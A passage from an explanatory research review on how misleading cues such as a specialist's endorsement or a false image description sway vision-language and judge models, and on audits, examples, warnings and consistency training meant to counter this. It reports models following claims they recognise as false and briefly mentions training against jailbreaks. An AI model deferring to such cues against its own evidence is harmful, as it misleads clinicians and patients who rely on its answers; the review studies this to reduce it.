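- The models had lost more on image questions, so there was more to win back.
- Visual evidence is often weak, so a sentence can easily outweigh it.
- The fixes only taught the models to reject whichever option the cue favoured.
- The models could already see that a claim was false and needed a push to act on it.

Dietrich's team measured the losses and the gains. The evidence for the other steps in these explanations comes from experiments on different models and questions, so applying it to the Toronto results is an inference.

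### Larger losses leave more to win back

The three cues lowered the models' scores by an average of 11.9 points on text questions and 43.0 on image questions. If a fix recovered the same share of the loss on both, it would gain about 3.6 times as many points on images. The table uses each fix's gain on text to predict its gain on images on that assumption. It gives three predictions because the published accounts don't make clear which cues the team used to measure the gains.

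| Cues used to measure the gains | Predicted audit gain on images | Predicted one-shot gain on images |
|---|---|---|
| All three, averaged | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| Authority only | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Complexity only | 24.6 | 17.6 |
| **Actual gain** | **15.8** | **24.9** |

The audit's gain falls within the predicted range, so the larger loss could explain it. The one-shot example's gain was 7 to 16 points higher than predicted, so the example must have done something on image questions that it did much less on text questions.

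This explanation uses measured losses but assumes that the share is constant. It also doesn't account for why the cues did so much more damage on images.

### One shift, two margins

A model can favour an answer strongly or only slightly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, studied how extra text changes that preference. They gave four small vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. For each question they calculated the decision margin, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers:

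$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

At a margin of 0, the model gives both answers the same probability. Each additional point multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 2.7.

The unrelated passage changed the margins in a regular way. If $m_0$ is the margin without the passage and $m_c$ the margin with it, then

$$m_c \approx a \cdot m_0 + b$$

This is called an affine shift. The number *a* was below 1, so every margin shrank, and *b* was negative, which pushed the answers towards "no".

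The same formula can describe a misleading cue if the margin compares the right answer with the option the cue favours. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −1. These invented numbers show what happens to a clear text question and a difficult image question:

| Question | Margin without the cue | Probability of the right answer | Margin with the cue | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
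| Clear text question | 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 88% |
| Difficult image question | 1.5 | 82% | −0.25 | 44% |

The model would have answered both questions correctly without the cue. With it, the model is less sure about the text question but still gets it right, and it gets the image question wrong. With these values of *a* and *b*, the cue flips every answer whose margin is between 0 and 2.

The invented values are close to real ones. Wang and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.55 and *b* at −1.05 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object is in a picture. A "yes" therefore stayed "yes" only if its original probability was almost seven times that of "no". Answers flipped most often when the original margin was close to zero. The formula also fitted multiple-choice questions fairly well.

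The way the prompt introduced the passage mattered a lot for some models. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers when the passage simply followed the question, but 42.0% when the prompt called it a caption possibly related to the image. InternVL3 changed about 8% either way.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the shift comes from attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar also blamed for the effect of opinions. A model's attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the passage comes at the expense of the image and the question. If these keep a share *λ* of the weight, then

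$$m_c \approx \lambda m_0 + (1 - \lambda) m_C$$

where $m_C$ is the contribution of the passage itself. This has the same form as the measured shift. The derivation assumes that the passage barely changes how the model scores the original material, and that the rest of the model responds roughly in proportion, so it is a simplified account of the cause.

The Toronto models' baseline accuracy was about 25 points lower on image questions than on text questions, which suggests that their margins on images were narrower. That would explain why the anchoring cue was almost harmless on text but very harmful on images, since a weak cue can overturn an answer only if its margin is narrow.

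Narrow margins explain the losses better than the gains. Suppose a fix halves the push in the invented example, so that *b* is −0.5. The image question with a margin of 1.5 ends up at 0.25, so the model's answer becomes correct again. But an image question with a margin of 0.5 ends up at −0.25, so the answer stays wrong.

The Toronto results suggest that many image questions were of the second kind. The anchoring cue was the weakest of the three, but on images it lowered scores by only 5.3 points less than the authority cue did, compared with 16.7 points less on text. A fix that only weakened the authority cue to the strength of the anchoring cue would therefore have gained much less on images than on text. To gain 15.8 or 24.9 points on images, the fixes must have weakened the cues far more than that, or worked in another way.

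The passages in this study were also irrelevant rather than misleading, and the models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) provides more direct evidence that images limit the influence of text. Bhowal and Mahanta asked two medical vision-language models to explain their answers to questions about radiology images. Another model then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether a finding was present, so that the text implied a different answer. The medical models then answered again with the edited text presented as evidence.

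MedGemma changed its answer in 55.9% of cases when the prompt included the original image and in 68.3% when a plain grey picture replaced it. For LLaVA-Med, the figures were 36.3% and 38.7%. The original image therefore made both models less likely to change their answers, but not by much. LLaVA-Med in particular may have been getting little evidence from the images, since it initially answered only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

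### Rejecting the favoured option

A fix could raise accuracy on image questions without making the model use the image any better. With the audit, the Toronto models scored 32%, close to the 33.3% they would have scored by rejecting the option the cue favours and guessing among the other three. With the example they scored 41%, well above that level. This comparison holds only if the cue points to a wrong option. The reported gains also average over all three cues, which may not be equally easy to reject. An authority cue can name its option, but with a complexity or anchoring cue the model may have to work out which option to reject.

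The match with the audit is less telling than it looks. To reach 32% by guessing alone, the models would have had to reject the favoured option on 97% of the questions and learn nothing from any of the images. But they had already answered about 16.5% of the image questions correctly under the cues without a fix. It is more realistic to assume that they kept those answers and that the fix changed some of the others. The gain from rejecting and guessing would then be

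$$\text{gain} = \frac{w \times r}{3}$$

where *w* is the share of all questions on which the model followed the cue to a wrong option, and *r* is the share of those on which the fix made it reject that option.

The value of *w* is uncertain. It was 83.5% if every wrong answer followed the cue, and about 72% if the models were as accurate as at baseline whenever they ignored the cue.

| | *w* = 83.5% | *w* = 72% |
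|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain, in points | 27.8 | 24.1 |
| Rejection rate needed for the audit's gain | 57% | 66% |
| Rejection rate needed for the example's gain | 89% | Over 100% |

The audit's whole gain could therefore come from the model rejecting the favoured option in about six out of ten cases and then guessing. To explain the one-shot example's gain in the same way, the model would have had to reject that option nearly every time, and with the lower value of *w* even that would not quite account for it. Some of the example's gain probably came from better use of the question or the image.

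The 41% alone doesn't prove this, though, because with the higher value of *w*, the models could have reached 44% by keeping the answers they already had right and guessing on the rest.

For text questions the arithmetic says little, because many of the models' wrong answers there may have had nothing to do with the cue.

### Knowing better and deferring anyway

The fourth explanation is that the model already has the visual information it needs, and the right instruction could lead the model to use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MM-SystemOneBias* with tasks such as classifying documents, judging whether a robot had succeeded and finding defects in industrial parts. Most of their models were decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers without writing out their reasoning. They compared these with the general-purpose vision-language models that developers had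 used to build most of them.

One test added a false description of something in the image. Decision models then failed 18.8% of the tasks they had previously got right, and general-purpose models failed 33.4%.

To test whether the models had failed to see the contradiction, the researchers took 456 of these cases and asked a separate yes-or-no question about each false description. The decision models rejected 86.5% of the false descriptions, but they answered 26.4% of the tasks wrongly when the same descriptions accompanied them. Some of these errors may have had other causes, since the decision models got about a quarter of the original tasks wrong across the whole benchmark.

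The researchers then added an instruction to consider the image first, and the error rate fell to 20.0%. Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had rejected the false claim when asked about it separately. The error rate in those cases fell from 21.5% to 14.7%, but only from 55.0% to 52.4% where the model had accepted the claim. An instruction can apparently help a model use information it has read correctly from the image, but it does little when the model has misread the image.

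This is good evidence that models can recognise a claim as false and still follow it. It also suggests how an audit might help more with image questions, where models may more often have visual knowledge that they fail to use. But the instruction removed only about a quarter of the errors. It would presumably remove fewer in models with weaker vision, and the image questions were hard for the Toronto models even without cues.

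The damage from false descriptions also varied by task. In cases the decision models had originally got right, they followed the false description 43% of the time in industrial defect detection but only 8% of the time in document classification. This fits the idea that weak evidence is easily outweighed, since a small scratch is harder to see than the layout of a letter. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of possible answers, which was two for defect detection and four for document classification.

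### When the added text is correct

In Li and colleagues' tests, decision models lost less accuracy than general-purpose models when a user, an earlier system or a tool proposed a wrong answer, but they also gained less when the proposed answer was right. With correct descriptions of the image, the general-purpose models gained an average of 10.3 points, while the decision models lost 3.4. The worst affected, TypeSafe Jev, lost 19.0 points.

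The decision models corrected some of their errors when they received the right answer, so they did not reject all added information. Irrelevant background material also lowered the accuracy of every model, which suggests that some of the losses with correct descriptions may occur because any added text is distracting.

The comparison also measures differences between models rather than the effect of a prompt. Li and colleagues tried the image-first instruction only with false descriptions, so its effect with correct ones is unknown. The effect of the Toronto fixes with correct suggestions is also unknown. If the audit worked mainly by making models reject the favoured option, it could do more harm on image questions when the suggestion is correct, because the model would have less evidence of its own to rely on.

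### Text inside the model's own reasoning

Audits usually involve asking a model to be wary of what other people say in the prompt. Bhowal and Mahanta found that who supposedly wrote a text can matter less than where it appears. They presented the same edited explanations under four labels and, in a separate test, inserted them into the model's own reasoning as if the model had written them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models adopted the answer the edited text implied.

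| How the text appeared | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model's own reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| Labelled "Evidence" | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| Labelled as a senior radiologist's note | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| Labelled as a medical student's note | 24.0 | 42.5 |
| Labelled as the model's own earlier finding | 16.0 | 45.9 |

LLaVA-Med followed the text far more often when it was part of the model's reasoning than when a label attributed it to the model. The difference between attributing the text to the senior radiologist and to the student was too small to be clear for LLaVA-Med, and statistically significant but under 4 points for MedGemma. Authority made a much larger difference in Mammen and colleagues' endorsement test on text questions.

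The effect of position could matter for reasoning models. If a model repeats a user's false claim, such as "the scan shows a fracture", in its chain of thought before an audit has addressed it, the claim may become harder to correct. The audit would then need to happen before the model starts describing the image. This is an extrapolation from two models with 7 and 4 billion parameters, and the position effect was much smaller in MedGemma.

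The two models also responded differently to being told to trust the edited text. MedGemma changed its answer in 55.9% of cases with that instruction and 46.9% without it, while LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference. An audit gives the opposite instruction, so its effect may well vary as much between models. Averages over ten models, like those from Toronto, might not show this variation.

### A dental study with no clear gap

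A study of dental and jaw imaging appears to contradict the Toronto results. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested five models on 100 text cases and 100 image cases, using three prompts for each case. Mean accuracy was 58.8% with a neutral prompt, 47.8% when a sentence in the prompt linked the finding to a wrong diagnosis, and 35.5% when a sentence attributed that diagnosis to a specialist. Whether a case used text or an image had no significant main effect on accuracy or on how often the models followed the misleading suggestion.

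A main effect compares all the text cases with all the image cases, including those with neutral prompts. A better test of the Toronto finding is whether the cues changed accuracy by different amounts on text and images. The result of that test was borderline (p = 0.054, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so the study doesn't rule out a modest difference.

However, the dental cases would probably have revealed a difference as large as Toronto's, where the authority cue lowered scores by 24 points more on image questions than on text questions. One model's loss over all 200 dental cases was uncertain by around 6 points either way. This implies an uncertainty of roughly 13 points either way for the difference between its text and image losses, and less for the five models together. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the two results conflict.

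| | Toronto experiment | Geduk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 text, 200 image | 100 text, 100 image |
| Answer format | Four options | Diagnosis in the model's own words |
| Models | Ten, half of them reasoning models | Five, without their extra reasoning modes |
| Accuracy without a cue | 84.8% text, 59.5% image | 58.8% overall |
| Loss with the authority cue | 21.1 points text, 44.9 image | 23.3 points overall |
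| Fixes tested | Audit and one-shot example | None |

Difficulty is the most likely reason the two studies conflict. Geduk and colleagues designed their text and image cases to be equally hard, while the image questions were much harder for the Toronto models. If cues mainly flip answers that a model only narrowly favors, hard text questions should be about as vulnerable as hard image questions. The two studies' results would then be consistent, and the large losses in Toronto would come more from the difficulty of the questions than from the images.

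The researchers in the dental study also found that, in eight of the ten combinations of model and cue, the models adopted the suggested diagnosis more often on cases they had originally got wrong than on those they had got right. Weak evidence would produce this pattern, but the researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly because they contain different cases.

The image cases may also have been easier to read than typical scans. Of the 100 images, 80 came from textbooks, so some models may have seen them in training. The prompt referred to "the image and accompanying scenario", which suggests that the written scenario supplied some of the evidence. Everything was in Turkish, which may have lowered accuracy on both text and image questions and made the two results more similar.

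The answer format could also matter. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer in its options, even if the model can't read the image. In an open question, the suggested diagnosis may be the only one in the prompt, whether the case uses text or an image.

The relation between the type of case and the overall rate of following the cue also varied significantly between models (p = 0.014), so testing different models might produce a different average gap.

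The cleanest test would use pairs of questions about the same patient, as Geduk and colleagues recommend. The heart-block question could appear once with the ECG described in words and once with the trace itself. If the model answered both versions equally well without a cue, any difference in how much a cue harmed its answers would come from the image.

Ideally, researchers would also measure the margins. Asking a model how sure it is would be a poor substitute, because when the dental prompts included the specialist's endorsement, the models reported almost the same confidence in their right and wrong answers.

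### What examples do on image tasks

The one-shot example produced larger gains on image questions than its text results would predict. To explain this by rejection of the favoured option alone, the models would have had to reject it almost every time, which is a lot to expect. The example may also have taught them something about the task. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues studied what models learn from correctly labelled medical images. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs, with various sets of examples in the prompt and no misleading cues.

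The models learned from the examples how common each label was. When more of the example lesions were malignant, the models called more of the test lesions malignant, even though the test images stayed the same. They also learned separate rates for different groups of patients. If the examples showed malignant lesions more often on darker skin, the models tended to predict malignancy more often for patients with darker skin.

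Equalising the rates left some side effects. GPT-4o initially predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin, but with balanced examples it did so roughly 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. More examples raised its F1 score for patients with darker skin and lowered it for those with lighter skin, even when all the examples showed light skin.

These prompts often contained dozens of examples, so Xu and colleagues' results don't show what a single example does. A single example shows only one image and one label. A negative example might pair a chest scan with the wrong answer "pneumonia" and a warning not to repeat the error. The model could learn from this to discount the expert in the prompt, or just to avoid answering "pneumonia".

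Copying the answer letter from the example can't explain the Toronto gain, because a model that did this would score about 25% on four-option questions if the right answers were evenly spread. Learning the task could explain part of the gain, since an unbiased example also helped GPT-4 on unbiased questions in BiasMedQA. Testing an unbiased example on the same image questions would show how much of the gain came from learning the task. Testing the biased example with and without an image would show whether the text alone was enough to produce the gain.

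### Errors with no sentence to disregard

Some images mislead a model even when the prompt is neutral. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models altered versions of familiar things, such as birds with three legs and Adidas logos with four stripes, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of 2025 scored 100% on the unaltered images but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version.

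Even that low average overstates how well the models did. One of the seven categories consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 51%, about what guessing would give. Without that category, the average was about 11%. The average for animals with an extra leg was 2%.

In these image questions, the model is misled by its own knowledge of what the object normally looks like, so an audit has no sentence to disregard. When the researchers wrote the object's name above the picture ("Adidas", for example), accuracy fell by another 4.49 points to 12.56%. The name pushed the model further toward the familiar answer, but an instruction to ignore opinions or false claims would not cover it, because the name was accurate and expressed no opinion about the number of stripes.

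The researchers also tried prompts that resemble an audit. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and telling them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70, about 2% and 3% of the accuracy gap between altered and unaltered images. Examples of altered animals with the correct counts didn't help, and some reasoning models treated the labels in the examples as possibly wrong.

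The image may still contain enough information for the right answer. Vo and colleagues tested a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, on images of animals with four or five legs. A simple classifier using the output of the model's vision component told them apart 95% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. As in Li and colleagues' tests, the model had the visual evidence but didn't use it. An instruction helped in Li and colleagues' tests because the opposing claim was in the prompt, whereas in Vo and colleagues' test the expectation of four legs came from training.

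When Vo and colleagues removed the background from images, accuracy rose by 21.09 points, more than ten times the gain from prompting the models to rely on the image. Removing the background is like deleting an opinion before the model answers, and both risk removing useful information. The surroundings of a logo don't affect how many stripes it has, but the tissue around a lesion on a scan may be part of the evidence.

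## Whether the fixes carry over to other kinds of bias

Someone who knew exactly which misleading sentence a prompt would contain could simply delete it. An audit or an example is worth having only if it also works on prompts its author didn't foresee. Four things can change between testing a fix and using it:

- The wording of the cue. An example about a professor who is certain of a diagnosis should also help when a department head "has no doubt". In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic study, the example with the peaches also helped with quite different irrelevant sentences.
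- The type of bias. The example about the professor may do nothing against a misleading detail in the patient's history.
- The task. A warning recovered a much larger share of GPT-3.5's loss in exam questions than in simulated consultations.
- The model. Lyu and colleagues' examples of biased and unbiased answers helped GPT-3.5-turbo on biomedical questions but badly hurt GPT-4o.

The fixes could plausibly succeed or fail on a new type of bias. A general instruction to disregard misleading cues doesn't name a specific bias, so it isn't limited to biases involving experts or irrelevant details. Recent models can presumably describe most well-known biases, and the instruction may only need to prompt them to use that knowledge.

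The opposing view is that each fix works only on the pattern it describes. An instruction to disregard misleading cues won't stop a model from relying on a specialist's opinion if the model treats that opinion as good evidence. A one-shot example would apply even more narrowly, since it shows a single case.

### A grid of recovered shares

To decide between these views, researchers could demonstrate one bias and test the model on all the others. With the three cues from the radiology experiment, they would write one example for each cue and try every example against every cue. They would also need a plain example without a cue, as a control, and a general audit that names no bias. The recovered shares in this grid are invented:

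| Fix | Authority cue | Complexity cue | Anchoring cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with an authority cue | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Example with a complexity cue | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Example with an anchoring cue | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Plain example | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| General audit | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Here each example recovers at least half of the loss from its own cue but little of the loss from the others. The plain example recovers nearly as much on those, so the models have learned almost nothing general about bias. A simple ratio expresses this:

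$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{share on other cues} - \text{share with plain example}}{\text{share on own cue} - \text{share with plain example}}$$

The examples average 55% on their own cues and 13% on the others, which gives a carry-over of 7%. A carry-over near 100% would mean that an example of one bias worked about as well against the others as against its own. The invented audit works less well than a matching example, but it works equally well against all three cues, as a general instruction should.

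Image questions would suit this experiment better than text questions. The anchoring cue lowered the Toronto models' accuracy by only 4.4 points on text, so a single point is 23% of the loss on text but 2.5% on images. Each cue would also need several wordings. Otherwise, a fix might fail on a new type of bias only because the wording was unfamiliar.

The size of the experiment would be manageable. It would compare six prompts (the five fixes and no fix) under seven conditions (no cue, three misleading cues and three correct ones). With 200 questions, that makes 8,400 answers per model, about five times as many as Dietrich's team collected before trying the fixes.

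None of the studies covered here filled such a grid for an audit or a single example. Schmidgall and colleagues used seven cues but always matched the warning and the example to the cue in the question, which fills only the diagonal. The closest evidence comes from models that grade other models' answers, and from training.

### Warning a grader about a named bias

Developers often use one language model to judge others, for example by choosing the better of two answers. The misleading feature is then part of an answer, such as a fake citation in the wrong one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B A4B) on seven biases, with 500 cases of each bias. For the authority bias cases, another model added invented references to wrong answers and made right answers sound casual. One wrong answer cited a 2021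 paper to support the claim that phones die if charged past 100%.

The standard prompt already included the instruction to "avoid any potential bias", which is in effect a very short general audit. The bias-aware prompt also named and described the specific bias. For authority bias, the description included the points that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that an answer that sounds unsure may still be right.

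Yin and colleagues also tried a method they call self-debiasing, in which the judge chooses an answer, writes a critique checking its choice for the named bias, and chooses again. The table gives averages over the three judges, calculated from the published results. For position bias, the score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. For the other biases, it is accuracy.

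| Bias | Feature that attracts the judge | Standard prompt (%) | Named warning (points) | Self-debiasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Invented citations | 67.0 | +15.7 | +10.5 |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer the answer | 91.3 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Confidence | Emphatic wording | 94.7 | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Sentiment | A positive tone | 83.8 | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| Position | Coming first | 83.7 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
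| Verbosity | Greater length | 88.5 | −0.1 | +6.9 |
| Formatting | A polished layout | 94.7 | −0.6 | +2.4 |

The authority result supports the view that each fix works only on the bias it targets. Even with a general line about bias in the prompt, Gemma chose correctly in only 51% of the authority cases, about the same as guessing. Describing the authority bias raised this to 74.8%. But Yin and colleagues never removed the general line, so its own effect is unknown. Their authority warning also described both parts of the manipulation, the added citations and the casual tone of the right answer, which is more help than most users could give.

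However, warning a judge about a bias by name does not always help. The warning raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, lowered it in 7 and made no difference in 1. The formatting warning slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and several scores had little room to rise.

There are also no results for the same answers without the added features, so we can't calculate what share of the loss each fix recovers or tell how much of a gain comes from better grading in general.

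### When nobody names the bias

Yin and colleagues repeated self-debiasing on Claude Opus 4.6 with two less specific critiques. One gave definitions of all seven biases without saying which applied. The other asked only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the choice. These are the gains over the standard prompt, in points:

| Bias | Bias named | List of seven | No bias named |
|---|---|---|---|
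| Position | +5.2 | +2.8 | +5.8 |
| Sentiment | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| Authority | +5.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Verbosity | +4.6 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Bandwagon | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Formatting | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Average | +3.1 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

A general critique produced only 56% of the average gain from a specific one, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that it is nearly as effective seems generous. It did as well as the specific critique on position and sentiment bias, but produced less than a quarter of the gain on authority, verbosity and bandwagon bias combined.

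A possible reason is that some cues look like evidence. A judge can easily accept that the order of two answers is irrelevant, but a citation, a longer explanation or the support of a majority is often a real sign of quality, so a judge looking for bias may not recognize it as a source of bias. If this is right, a general audit should work least well against a specialist's opinion or a striking fact about the patient, which are the cues a doctor is most likely to include. But the pattern comes from one model, and the explanation was proposed after the results were known.

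For example, in one of its failures, Claude was asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed, and it chose the answer that cited the paper as documenting a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude looked for authority bias by name and recognised that the paper was fraudulent, but it found no bias in the choice because the answer was relevant to the question.

Of the 106 authority cases that Claude got wrong under the standard prompt, self-debiasing corrected 28 and the advance warning corrected 62. The advance warning's better result is encouraging for audits, which also come before the answer. For authority and verbosity bias, listing seven biases worked nearly as well as naming the right one, so people writing an audit may not need to know which bias to expect. However, every bias in the test was on the list, so the test doesn't show whether the list helps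 with unlisted ones.

Yin and colleagues also tested an external critic, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the three biases outside its training, the critic lowered the judges' accuracy in five of nine cases, which they take as a failure to generalise. But it also made all three judges worse on position bias, which was part of its training, and Gemma's consistency there fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. It helped all three judges with authority bias, which was not part of its training. Unfamiliar biases therefore can't fully explain the critic's errors.

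### A general warning about altered images

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a warning that named no particular manipulation. They studied vision-language models that score how well a picture matches the instruction used to generate it. They altered the pictures in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as brightening them, adding black borders, drawing boxes around objects or printing the instruction on the picture.

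The warning told the judge to "disregard any superficial or stylistic perturbations" that didn't affect the match. The test covered one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and seven alterations. Altered pictures scored on average 5.2% higher than the originals without the warning and 5.4% higher with it. Asking the model to reason step by step gave a difference of 5.3%.

The warning lowered the average score of the unaltered pictures from 1.36 to 1.27, so the judge became stricter with every picture but no better at ignoring the alterations.

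This is the most direct evidence against a general instruction, though it has limits. A model may be unable to disregard brightness because brightness isn't a statement it can set aside. But the model could read and dismiss the instruction printed on the picture, and there the warning reduced the inflation only from 5.8% to 5.3%.

It's also unclear whether the higher scores were worse. Human raters gave pictures in these categories about 2.5 on average, so if the judge used the same scale, the alterations moved its scores slightly closer to theirs. Hwang and colleagues measured a small inconsistency in scoring, whereas a misleading cue in a medical question can lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

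### Biases that nobody has listed

To find biases that a list would miss, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built an automatic search. It starts with seven known biases and repeats the following steps up to four times:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to a known bias.
2. The model under study chooses between right and wrong answers, and explains its choices.
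3. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more errors.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names any biases it finds and merges similar ones.
5. The teacher rewrites a separate set of wrong answers to appeal to each new bias. If the model then makes more errors, the bias joins the list.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly. Rewriting wrong answers to appeal to these biases raised the models' error rates by an average of 6.9 points.

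The counts probably exaggerate how many separate biases there are. Any increase in errors counts as a bias, and one bias in Qwen3-8B raised its error rate only from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three more mistakes on 620 pairs. The same model's list includes "educational value bias", "educational bias", "information bias" and "actionable information bias", which sound very similar. Even so, a warning only about authority, complexity and anchoring would leave out most of the list.

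Biases can also carry over between models, whether or not the fixes do. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make a harder test for five much stronger models. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%, and the average increase was 25.9 points. Some of this increase arose because they kept only questions that another capable model had got wrong in both orders. A fairer comparison would use the original versions of the same questions.

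Researchers could use this search to test an audit on held-out biases by writing the audit before running the search. Lai and colleagues instead used the discovered biases for training. Training on preference data that included them lowered Mistral-7B's error rate on a general test of judges from 14.3% to 13.3%, while training on the original data raised it to 20.6%.

### Prompts against social stereotypes

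Researchers have compared many more prompts for social bias than for misleading cues. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They measured how much the choice of occupation changed when the pronoun was male instead of female, with 0% meaning no difference.

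Llama 3 8B scored 27.8% without a fix. A short debiasing instruction lowered the score to 25.8%, while four methods that made the model explain or reconsider its answer raised it slightly. Asking the question first with neutral placeholders and then again with the original terms worked much better, lowering the score to 5.7%.

This success didn't clearly extend to other models. Sivakumar and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each model's pattern of bias across occupations before and after prompting, where 1 is a perfect match. The placeholder strategy lowered this correlation from 0.98 to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, but left it at 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.95 in Mistral 7B and 0.93 in Falcon 40B.

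However, correlation is a poor measure of whether a fix works. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the pattern would be the same, so the correlation would stay at 1. The figures show that the same occupations still leaned the same way in the other models, but they don't show that the strategy failed to reduce the bias.

Another strategy was to state the reverse of common stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men. This reversed the pattern in both Llama models and Mistral but not in Falcon, where the correlation was still 0.87. The strategy is a patch, since it pushes answers about particular occupations in the opposite direction. The researchers found no strategy that worked consistently across models, tasks and groups, including those defined by age, religion and nationality.

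These results are only indirect evidence about misleading cues. Like the expectation that animals have four legs, a stereotype comes from the model's training, so the prompt contains no cue to disregard. Half of the sentences were also ambiguous and had no correct answer. The study is a good reason to test a fix on several models before relying on it, but it doesn't show whether an example about an expert would help a model ignore an irrelevant fact.

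### Training on one bias and testing on others

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to resist one kind of bias also reduces others. They first had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer ordinary questions with written reasoning. They then added a user's suggested answer to each question and trained the model to give the same reasoning as before. They chose the suggestions at random, so some were right. The method needs no correct answers, because the model's response to the original question serves as the target.

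They trained the model only on suggested answers, then tested it on that bias and eight others. The table shows how many percentage points each bias added to the rate at which the model gave the biased wrong answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on clean questions only.

| Bias | Before | Control | Trained on suggested answers |
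|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares that marked right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Misleading outcome of a bet | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
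| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training reduced the bias it targeted by 86% and the held-out biases by an average of 37%, compared with 28% and 12% for the control. With the control as the baseline instead of the plain example, the carry-over formula gives about 43%, so a good part of the effect extended to other biases. Training against bias from a user's opinion even reduced bias from an irrelevant fact, which suggests that different cues partly work in the same way.

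The training barely reduced the bias from flawed arguments and didn't reduce the bias from the order of answers at all. Chua and colleagues suggest that a flawed argument leads the model to copy bad reasoning, whereas the other cues mostly draw it towards an option. The order of answers adds no text for the model to ignore. The training also didn't make answers more consistent when the researchers only reworded a question.

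The main version used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and reduced held-out biases by 37%. With only one wording, the reduction was 20%, not far above the control's 12%. This is discouraging for a one-shot example, which has only one wording, although learning from a prompt may work differently from training.

Training had a small side effect on ordinary questions, where accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. All the suggestions in the main tests were wrong, so those tests don't show whether the model also rejected correct ones.

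In later work that builds on this idea, Irpan, Turner and colleagues apply consistency training to jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety rules) as well as user biases. They point out that the model generates its own fresh training targets, so they don't go out of date as a fixed set of answers would.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. The researchers add claims about what most people choose and make exactly half of them right. The model earns extra reward for resisting a wrong claim but none for agreeing with a right one. *Treat Bias as Noise*, a presentation of the same method at the ICML 2026 conference, explains that the aim is for models to learn that cues are unreliable, rather than learn to follow or reject them. A single negative example can't teach this, because the only cue it shows points to a wrong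 answer.

The method was trained only on claims about majorities. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-4B, in per cent, on validation questions with two options:

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 66.2 | 80.8 |
| Misleading majority claim | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Misleading authority claim | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| Misleading distraction | 45.9 | 73.9 |

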